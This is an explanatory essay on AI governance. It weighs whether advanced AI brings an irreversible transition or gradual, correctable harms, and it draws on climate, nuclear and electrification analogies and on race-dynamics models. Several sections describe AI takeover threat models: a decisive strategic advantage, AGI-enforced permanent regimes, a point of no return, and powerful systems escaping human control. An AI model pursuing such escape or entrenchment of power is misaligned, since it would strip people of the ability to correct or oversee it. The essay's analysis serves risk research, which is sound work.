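# AI Development as Irreversible Transition or Gradual Accumulation, and What the Climate and Nuclear Analogies Imply for Governance

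## What irreversible transition and gradual accumulation mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the set of laws, standards, treaties and company rules that steer how people build and use AI systems. People who work on it disagree about when institutions should be in place. Some want them ready before AI crosses a threshold, because they expect that nobody will be able to correct mistakes afterwards. Others want them to grow as harms appear, because they expect to have time to notice and repair each one.

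This difficulty is older than AI and is usually called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to shape while it is young, which is also when its effects are hardest to foresee. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) connects the dilemma to the "pacing problem", the tendency of new technology to develop faster than the rules for it, partly because companies know more than regulators, pay better salaries and lobby against change. How much the dilemma matters depends on what a late response can achieve. Waiting may be sensible if acting late is merely harder, but not if it cannot work at all. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether the change AI brings resembles the arrival of nuclear weapons, the slow warming of the climate, or the spread of an ordinary technology such as electricity.

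### Speed and reversibility

People in this debate often merge the question of how fast a change comes with the question of whether anyone can undo it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor begin by asking whether progress will be gradual, "allowing people and institutions to adapt", or will come in jumps that lead to massive disruption. That wording pairs slow with manageable and fast with unmanageable. Writers who fear an AI catastrophe often make the same pairing by picturing the irreversible disaster as abrupt.

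A slow change leaves more time to respond, which is some reason to associate gradual change with reversibility. But having more time doesn't guarantee that a change can be reversed. History has examples of both fast and slow changes that were reversible, and of both kinds that were not.

| | Reversible | Practically irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Sudden** | The Flash Crash of 2010 | The invention of the atomic bomb |
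| **Gradual** | The thinning of the ozone layer | The spread of electricity |

In the Flash Crash, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Automated trading probably contributed, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. The atomic bomb came seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938. Governments can dismantle warheads, but they cannot erase the knowledge of how to build them. The ozone layer thinned over decades as gases from refrigerators and spray cans accumulated in the atmosphere. Governments phased out the gases under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering.

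Electricity is the most instructive of the four because people with different views of AI appeal to it. Narayanan and Kapoor use it as a model of slow change. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains hardly showed in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, use electricity as a model of irreversible change. They argue that trying to eliminate it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, since hospitals and trade depend on it.

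Both views are right, but about different things. In the late nineteenth century, unregulated power lines killed a number of people in New York, and the city forced the wires underground, which ended that particular harm without giving up electricity. Anyone who calls AI irreversible therefore has to specify what can't be reversed: the presence of the technology, some harm it does, or the loss of people's power to correct such harms. Hardly anyone disputes that AI in some form is here to stay, so the serious disagreement is about whether people could permanently lose the power to correct its harms.

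### Practical irreversibility

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone speak of "practically" irreversible change because it is very hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. They start from an existing definition, under which an irreversible change has long-lasting effects, cannot be undone except perhaps at enormous cost, and creates, damages or destroys something that has no working substitute. They add that a change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time.

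The test assumes that people want to reverse the change, so a change that persists only because nobody cares enough to undo it does not count as irreversible. Its result may differ over time, because later generations may have means that the present one lacks. The test does not specify how large the group trying to reverse the change may be. No single country can undo the effect of nuclear weapons on war between great powers, but all the nuclear states acting together could undo a good part of it. People who disagree about whether an AI race is irreversible may therefore be disagreeing about whether the rivals could ever act together.

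Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe two ways a technology can become hard to remove. People may come to depend on it, as with electricity, or it may change incentives, as nuclear weapons changed what a great power risks by going to war.

They also classify changes by breadth. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations but not most of daily life, while electricity transformed nearly everything. They call AI "narrowly transformative" if it irreversibly changes a single area such as policing or warfare, which wider use of AI surveillance or autonomous weapons could do without any further technical advance. "Transformative AI" would change most important aspects of life. The highest level, "radically transformative AI", would match the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, shifting the basic measures of human well-being or reversing trends that people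 had thought irreversible.

A change confined to one domain is easier to correct than a broad one, because the rest of society still functions and can respond. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether narrow changes will come first and serve as warnings. They note that a radical innovation could have its largest effects without any smaller ones beforehand.

### Thresholds, hysteresis and lock-in

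A threshold is a level of some quantity beyond which a system moves to a different state. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, compares it to a glass that shatters all at once under smoothly rising pressure. A gradual cause can have a sudden effect, so whether a change is gradual may depend on whether the question is about the cause or the effect. AI researchers also use "threshold" for a level of ability in a model. In a 2025 guide for their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat these capability thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for transformative effects in the world, so a model can cross one without society changing much.

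A system has hysteresis when returning a cause to its old level does not return the system to its old state. Water has a freezing threshold but essentially no hysteresis, because it freezes and melts at the same temperature, zero degrees. A shallow lake does have hysteresis. When fertiliser from nearby fields passes a certain concentration, algae take over and the clear water turns murky. The concentration then has to fall much further than that threshold before the lake clears, because the algae have shaded out the plants that used to hold the mud in place. Hysteresis makes a change harder to reverse than to prevent, but does not by itself make it irreversible.

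Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power persist for a very long time because nothing inside the system can displace them. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of a robust totalitarian regime. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the word more loosely, for any technology so widespread that changing course becomes extremely difficult, such as the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878. The keyboard seems a weak case by their own test. A government determined to change the layout could probably do so within a generation, whereas a totalitarian regime removes the people who would want to replace it. A permanent change can also be good. Clarke and Whittlestone use "trajectory change" for anything that persistently alters how good the world is, and their examples include the elimination of all disease.

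### Structural risk

Most discussions of AI risk used to sort harms into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person uses it for unethical ends. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that these categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes. They added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and competition among actors. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, which ran as designed and was not misused. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped cause a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons.

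One way to recognise a structural risk is to imagine one of the actors behaving better, such as a more careful engineer or a less malicious criminal. If the danger would stay about the same, its cause lies in the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

Real cases tend to be mixtures. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

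Structural harms are often gradual, but they can also be sudden. Competitive pressure can produce a war in weeks, or erode privacy over many years as personal data become easier to collect and sell. In either case, one actor changing its mind does little to undo the harm.

### Harms that stop and harms that build up

A flow harm is one whose size at any moment depends on what people are doing at that moment, so it stops when its cause stops. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Switching off such a tool doesn't help the patients it has already harmed, but it prevents the tool from harming more.

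A stock harm depends on a total that has built up. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is the standard case. In the simplest model, a stock *S* receives an inflow *E* each year and loses a fraction *d* of itself:

*S*(next year) = (1 − *d*) × *S*(this year) + *E*

Suppose the stock is 400 units, the inflow is 10 units a year and the loss rate, *d*, is 1% a year. The stock gains 10 units and loses 4 in the first year, a net rise of 6. If the inflow is halved, the stock still rises by 1. If the inflow stops altogether, half of the stock is still there 69 years later. If *d* were 50%, half would be gone after one year. A stock harm can therefore be entirely reversible or effectively permanent for anyone alive today, depending on *d*.

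The same reasoning applies when a stock of something good runs down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. Turning the AI off would not restore those skills, because people would not have trained in them.

In practice, *d* may not stay constant. Societies repair harms through courts, elections, journalism and regulators, and some of the harms people expect from AI would affect these same institutions. If harm weakens them, *d* shrinks as *S* grows, and the stock may stop falling even after the inflow has ended. There can then be a point of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome, and it may pass well before the damage is visible.

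### The three positions

The transition view is that competition over advanced AI changes the course of civilisation once and permanently, so the choices that matter come before or during the change. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse hold a version of this view in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Toby Ord also hold versions of it, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists their views among the conventional accounts of a rapid AI takeover.

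The correctable-accumulation view is that AI spreads slowly and its harms build up in ways that institutions can notice and repair. Its best-known defenders, Narayanan and Kapoor, argue that people have many chances to intervene because a new capability goes through a long series of steps before it affects society.

On the accumulation-to-collapse view, many smaller harms or losses of human influence add up until recovery is no longer possible. Kasirzadeh holds this view, as do Kulveit and colleagues, who expect incremental progress to end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

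Measured by speed, the two accumulation views are closer to each other than either is to the transition view. Narayanan and Kapoor even accept much of Kasirzadeh's list of dangers, including mass surveillance and the erosion of trust, and call them extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". In the model above, they think that *d* can stay high enough. Measured by reversibility, however, Kasirzadeh belongs with Bostrom. The positions can also overlap. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that everything depends on whether AI systems seize control, and expect many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, so the transition they describe includes a good deal of accumulation.

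### Why an analogy need not be a close match

People on all sides compare AI most often to nuclear weapons and climate change, though neither is much like AI. Nuclear weapons are a single kind of military device and greenhouse gases are an unwanted by-product, whereas AI systems are the intended product and have uses across the whole economy. An analogy can still guide the design of institutions, because institutions respond to particular features of a problem. Inspection is useful wherever rivals cannot take each other's word, whether about warheads or data centres, and a cap on the total amount of something makes sense wherever the harm depends on that amount. Hatz (2025) points out in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that even a precedent that would fail for AI can be informative.

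Anyone who compares AI to nuclear weapons needs to say which feature they mean. Writers usually cite nuclear weapons as an example of sudden change, but Kasirzadeh cites the steady growth of nuclear arsenals, alongside greenhouse gases, as a model of gradual accumulation. "AI is like nuclear weapons" could refer to the arrival of the bomb in the summer of 1945 or to the forty years of stockpiling that followed, and each meaning would lead to different advice for governments.

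## The case that AI competition is an irreversible transition

People hold the transition view for different reasons. Some point out that nobody can uninvent AI. Others think that the leading developer or country could turn a short lead into permanent dominance, or that competition leaves no developer free to stop. Still others expect advanced AI to keep a regime or a set of values in place indefinitely. Any one of these four arguments could be right even if the others are wrong. Most of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable human work at least as well as people can.

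### Knowledge that nobody can uninvent

A government can demolish a dam it regrets building, but it cannot remove a technique that thousands of engineers know. A trained AI model is also hard to get rid of, because anyone who has the file can copy it.

AI techniques are hard to keep secret, too. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI announced it with a graph of how its performance rose with the computing power it spent on answering, and according to the essay, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train their own on its output, or take a chip apart to see how it works. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them.

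Permanent knowledge becomes a problem if some capability is safe only as long as nobody uses it, because restraint then has to last as long as the knowledge does. If an agreement not to build a dangerous system has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, its chance of lasting a century is about 37% (0.99^100).

Still, this argument shows only that AI is here to stay, which people who expect its harms to be correctable already accept. It also weakens the case for a permanent winner, because a leader whose techniques spread this easily will struggle to stay ahead.

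### From a short lead to lasting dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The usual account of how AI could provide one relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over improving AI. If this speeds up progress, a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their Forethought paper on the intelligence explosion, expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If progress were ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the earlier pace.

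A leader might use such a gap to win a war, but it might also simply outgrow everyone else. Two economies that grow at the same steady percentage keep the same relative size, so if the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's today, it will still be eight times as large in a century. That could change once AI and robots can do most work. Output would then buy labour, labour would produce more output, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world models this with the formula

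*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Take *k* = 0.01, a leader with an output of 2 and a follower with an output of 1. At the start the leader grows at 2% a year and the follower at 1%. After 25 years the leader's economy is three times the size of the follower's, after 45 years eleven times, and after 49 years fifty-one times. In year 50 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it must break down at some point. The argument needs it to hold for long enough that the follower no longer matters.

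Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and it could not outgrow the other three quarters if those countries traded with one another. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. A share that large is plausible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. A leading country might also cut off trade. No country makes everything it needs, especially advanced chips, so this might reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level for a while, but a leader whose economy was doubling every year might accept that loss.

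A stronger objection, according to the essay, is that followers can copy the leader's technology. Adopting a technology is much faster and cheaper than discovering it, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. AGI might even speed up the copying. American companies would have a vast supply of cheap expertise, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. The companies would compete to sell their AI's advice to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its own companies from making very profitable sales. The essay tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It argues that such an effort would most likely come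 from an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

No one knows how long a lead a country would need to outgrow the rest of the world. In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argues that secrets will become much easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because no human will know them or be able to leak them. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start ("Years definitely, months maybe") and no one attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. A lead of months is therefore enough only if automating research does make secrets much easier to keep.

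The political scientist James Fearon doubts that military dominance is attainable. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an operation realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

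Fearon's argument is strong against conquest but weaker against a leader who has no need to invade, and Bostrom's definition covers domination by any means. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Forethought researchers suggest that a country that claimed resources in space first could come to dominate the others without attacking them. Its rivals would keep their territory and their missiles but have little say in anything else. However, they might use those missiles, or threaten to, to prevent the leader from becoming dominant.

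Belief in a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if the belief is false. The defence analyst Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, points out that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do. A government that expects a rival to become unbeatable next year has a reason to attack this year. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* uses this point to criticise American policy, arguing that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, shares the worry but thinks a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow one, because she considers the uncertain period before AGI arrives the most dangerous.

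### Why developers may not be free to stop

A developer who fears a disaster could slow down, but a rival may not. Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion describes two effects of this. Countries that take shortcuts on safety get ahead, so power passes to the least scrupulous, and the more scrupulous countries lower their standards to keep up. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also contributed to the 2025 collection, argues that companies are already taking such shortcuts.

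A small game with invented numbers makes the reasoning easier to check. Two developers each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to go carefully or fast. The risk of a disaster that hurts both is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 30% if both are. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one wins 90% of the time. Otherwise each wins half the time. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a disaster costs *D*. With *p* for the risk of disaster, each developer's expected payoff is

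(1 − *p*) × chance of winning − *p* × *D*

A developer who goes fast against a careful rival can therefore expect a payoff of 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15 × *D*, which is 0.765 − 0.15*D*. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| A developer who goes | Against a careful rival | Against a fast rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Carefully** | 0.475 − 0.05*D* | 0.085 − 0.15*D* |
| **Fast** | 0.765 − 0.15*D* | 0.35 − 0.30*D* |

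If *D* is 1, a disaster is as much worse than losing as winning is better. Against a careful rival, a developer receives 0.615 by going fast and 0.425 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it receives 0.05 by going fast and −0.065 by being careful. Each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and receive 0.05, although each would have received 0.425 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer is reckless or wants this outcome, but neither can prevent it by slowing down alone.

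The result changes if a disaster is worse. Against a fast rival, speed adds 0.265 to a developer's prospects of winning and 0.15*D* to the expected loss from disaster, so it is no longer worthwhile once *D* passes about 1.8. Against a careful rival, it adds 0.29 to the prospects of winning and 0.10*D* to the expected loss, so the threshold is 2.9. Between these two values the game resembles chicken, because each developer would like to be the only fast one but would hold back if sure that the other was going fast. Above 2.9 there is no dilemma, because each developer does better by being careful whatever the other does.

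Whether competition leaves developers no choice therefore depends on *D*, which measures how much worse they believe a disaster would be than losing. Fear of AI raises *D*, but fear of a rival lowers it. Even a government that expects a disaster to cause human extinction can have a *D* close to zero, far below 2.9, if it thinks the rival's victory would be nearly as bad.

The developers may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Suppose one has a *D* of 5 and the other a *D* of 1. The worried developer stays careful, but the unworried one goes fast, and this alone triples the risk of disaster to 15%. The unworried developer also wins nine times out of ten, which puts it in charge of the technology.

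### What more detailed race models add

Real developers can choose from more than two speeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team's capability is drawn at random, and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity expresses the same idea as *D* on another scale, with *D* = (1 − *e*)/*e*. The simple game's turning points of 1.8 and 2.9 correspond to an enmity of about 0.36 and 0.26.

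When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chooses safety *s* and is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so at that level the runner-up has no reason to overtake. Closer rivals therefore make disaster more likely in this model. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows the leader a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

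More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. Information about capabilities raises it too. For two teams with maximum enmity, and capability varying over the same range as safety, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give a 50% risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everybody knows every team's capability. With five teams the figures are 80% and 83%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero without this information and to 42% with it. These results count against Kreps's hope that an open race would be safer, although Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

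The finding about close rivals depends on how a race ends. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can deploy a technology at once or wait until they understand its risks better. The state that is behind, the laggard, can still win by gambling on an unsafe version. If the two are only moderately hostile, the laggard gambles only if it catches up, so a close race is riskier. If they are very hostile and the laggard is reasonably capable, it gambles because it has no better chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. An outside power that wanted to make the race safer would need to know how hostile the rivals were before deciding whether to help the laggard.

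Stafford and colleagues also found that safety work can raise the total risk, an effect known as risk compensation. The simple game can reproduce this effect when *D* is 4, where both developers are careful and the risk of disaster is 5%. If safety researchers halve every risk in the game, to 2.5%, 7.5% and 15%, going fast becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers then speed up and face a 15% risk, three times the original, and the expected payoff to each falls from 0.275 to −0.175. For two fast developers to be safer than the two careful ones were, the research would have to cut the original risks more than sixfold. If *D* is 1, however, both developers are already going fast, and halving the risks reduces the chance of disaster from 30% to 15%.

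None of these numbers comes from observing AI companies. The models help identify which facts matter, such as how much rivals mind losing and what they know about each other, but they do not establish that any actual race is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Regimes and values that last indefinitely

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced technology could remove each of the causes that have changed or ended past regimes: rulers die, the next generation has different values, subjects rebel, foreigners interfere, and new inventions disrupt plans. He is answering a plausible objection, that future regimes will also change or end because every past one has. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball bounces unpredictably but always settles in a slot.

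*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes one way a dominant power could make a constitution permanent, and MacAskill summarises the argument. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and enforce it. It gives that AGI control of the police and the army, or builds all police and military robots to obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that do not. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all. Later versions might drift from the original purpose as they learn, so the power periodically reloads the original to check them. This would be like letting Americans ask James Madison what a clause of the US Constitution meant.

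A dictator would gain even more. Today even the harshest ruler depends on soldiers and officials who can desert. Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion points out that a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would remove that check. MacAskill raises the possibility of a Stalin who could live indefinitely and staff the Politburo and the army with copies of his own mind. Such a state might not even need to spy on its citizens if most of them were AI systems it had designed to approve of the regime.

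MacAskill's concept of lock-in covers both states that nobody can leave and cases where rulers could change course at any time but never will. He regards the latter as among the central cases. Without claiming certainty, he estimates that the expected variation in how valuable the future turns out to be will shrink by about a third this century, with most of the reduction coming from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

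The strength of this argument depends on what "indefinitely" means. For a regime to last a million years on average, its chance of collapse has to be about one in a million each year. No record of past institutions could support an estimate that small, and a list of known causes of collapse may be incomplete. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, names lock-in as one of the two weakest points in Karnofsky's own case for the importance of this century, and calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The scheme for a permanent constitution also requires giving an AGI a goal and being sure the AGI will keep it, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

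But much of the objection applies only to astronomical timescales. A regime that lasted three hundred years and then decayed would still be practically irreversible for everyone who lived under it, because no group could remove it. For governance decisions, that is nearly as bad as a regime that never ends.

### The point of no return

If a change is irreversible, the date that matters for planning is the last day people can prevent it. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines the date of takeover as the point when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. That point could come years before any AI system holds visible power.

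He gives three examples. In the first, a company has built a superhuman AGI and keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it, meaning make it reliably do what people want. Other companies are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing them down has become politically impossible. In the third, AI is not yet capable of much beyond persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government will take warnings about AI seriously.

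Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes a similar point about existential catastrophes in general. Ord says people should concentrate on when they can still act rather than on when the catastrophe happens. An existential catastrophe, in Ord's sense, destroys humanity's long-term potential, so it can happen only once and nobody can learn from an earlier one. It is decisive but need not be sudden. Ord gives the example of climate change, whose effects may come long after the chance to prevent them has gone.

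Only the first of Kokotajlo's three examples depends on a powerful new system, and the other two could develop over years. Kokotajlo accepts that people may lose influence gradually and that the loss may already have begun. His argument therefore supports acting early, but not the view that the transition would be abrupt. A practical drawback is that nobody can observe a point of no return when it passes, and people can disagree about its date even afterwards. This makes it hard to refute either a warning that the point is close or a claim that it has already passed.

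### If no one gains dominance

If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, technology spreads quickly, and no country or company ever dominates the rest, then the argument from decisive strategic advantage fails, although leaders who still believed it could start a war over it. Nobody could uninvent AI even then, because it is easy to copy, and that ease of copying would be one reason nobody dominated.

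The argument about the freedom to stop would still partly hold if developers stopped believing in a permanent victory. The prize would then be smaller, which would raise *D*, the ratio of the harm from a disaster to the value of the prize. In the simple game, cutting the prize to a third raises *D* from 1 to 3, which is enough to make both developers careful. A race for ordinary profits or a temporary military advantage could still be a prisoner's dilemma if people thought the possible disaster was modest. It would be much harder to explain why anyone would race for those prizes if they expected the disaster to kill them.

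Lock-in could happen without a world ruler. Forethought's essay on path-dependence points out that a single country could use AGI to make its regime permanent, as long as it kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty that AGI enforced in both. If defence became much easier than attack, the balance of power between countries might last forever. Nuclear deterrence could contribute to this, because the weapons that stop one state from conquering the world would also stop outsiders from removing a regime that had made itself permanent at home. Several such regimes could exist side by side.

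## The case that AI spreads gradually and its harms can be corrected

Most arguments for an irreversible transition start from what an AI system can do in a laboratory and infer its effects on the world. One example is the argument that the first developer to build AGI will gain lasting dominance. Narayanan and Kapoor think the path from capability to effects is long, and that people can correct a great deal along the way. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, even puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

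The two describe what they consider the median outcome, without assigning probabilities, and they don't claim to know what comes after a world with much more advanced AI. They also exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, but this is a large omission in a debate about rival states.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often call AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models that can summarise speech. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as software that drafts a doctor's notes from a consultation. Adoption is a person or firm's decision to use the product, and one hospital may adopt the software within months. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, often with changes to organisations, laws and habits. It takes longer,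 because most hospitals have to buy the software, retrain their staff and settle who is liable when the notes are wrong.

The distinction matters because faster research shortens the whole process only slightly if most of the time goes to later stages. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a method takes 2 years to invent, 5 years to become a reliable product and 20 years to spread, for a total of 27. If AI researchers invented methods ten times faster, the total would fall to 25.2 years.

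The later stages are slow partly because they depend on each other. Developers learn what a product needs by watching people use it, and people use it more as it improves. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which more driving produces better data, which then improves the driving. But that loop took over two decades because a mistake on a public road can kill someone. Office work has a milder version of the problem. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so developers have to learn it sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm.

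Test scores provide little information about these stages. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. But the exam tests memory of the law, which language models are good at, far more than the judgement needed to prepare a case.

### Why high-stakes uses lag

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors do the most harm. As evidence, they list about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these tools rely on simple regression, a decades-old statistical technique. Few use more complex machine learning, and Narayanan and Kapoor found none that use modern language-model methods.

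They think safety is a major reason AI spreads slowly, because complex models fail in ways that testers miss. Epic's sepsis tool, which did badly in hospitals, had looked accurate in the company's own tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. The model was partly predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made, and in real use that information was missing when the prediction mattered. Regulators slow adoption further. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems.

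The sepsis tool supports only half of the argument, though. It shows that complex models are hard to test, but hospitals bought it anyway. The same essay criticises New York City for a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and calls many of the uses of AI in the US Department of Government Efficiency dubious. Those examples are hard to reconcile with its statement that rapid adoption in consequential tasks had not yet occurred. Caution seems to be common in regulated fields, but not guaranteed.

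### The electrification of factories

The main historical evidence comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 study by the economic historian Paul David. Edison opened his central generating station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't pass one half until around 1920, and the large productivity gains came in the following decade.

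The layout of a steam-powered factory explains much of the delay. A single engine turned a long shaft beneath the ceiling, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners built compact factories of several storeys and placed machines according to how much power each needed. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with one big motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel and changed little else.

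The gains came once engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant, inside a lighter single-storey building, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. Workers gained autonomy, so firms had to hire and train differently. David estimates that this change accounted for roughly half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

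The owners who waited had good reason to, since their old plants still worked and tearing one down to rearrange it rarely paid. The new layout therefore spread mainly as growing industries built new factories, helped by cheaper electricity after about 1914. A firm that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures resembles an owner who swapped the engine for a motor, and the bigger gains come only after someone redesigns the work.

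David wrote about dynamos to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, so the pattern of delayed gains has at least two good examples. But AI might help redesign the factory or office around it, which neither a dynamo nor a 1990 computer could do.

### Capability and power

Slow diffusion would offer little protection if a single system could seize control soon after its invention. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by distinguishing capability from power, a distinction they develop further in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025). Capability is a property of the system itself, its capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, while power is the ability to change the environment and depends on what people connect the system to and let it do.

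They find both capabilities and powers in a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, while ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people are powers that somebody would have to grant.

The feared outcome therefore takes two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems power, and powerful systems then escape human control. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, tend to regard the first step as unavoidable and try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep growing, but they would stop it from giving AI systems power. Their tools come largely from ordinary engineering, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and giving each program access only to what its task requires. They also expect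 organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so a robot that steals paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly would never get to run a factory.

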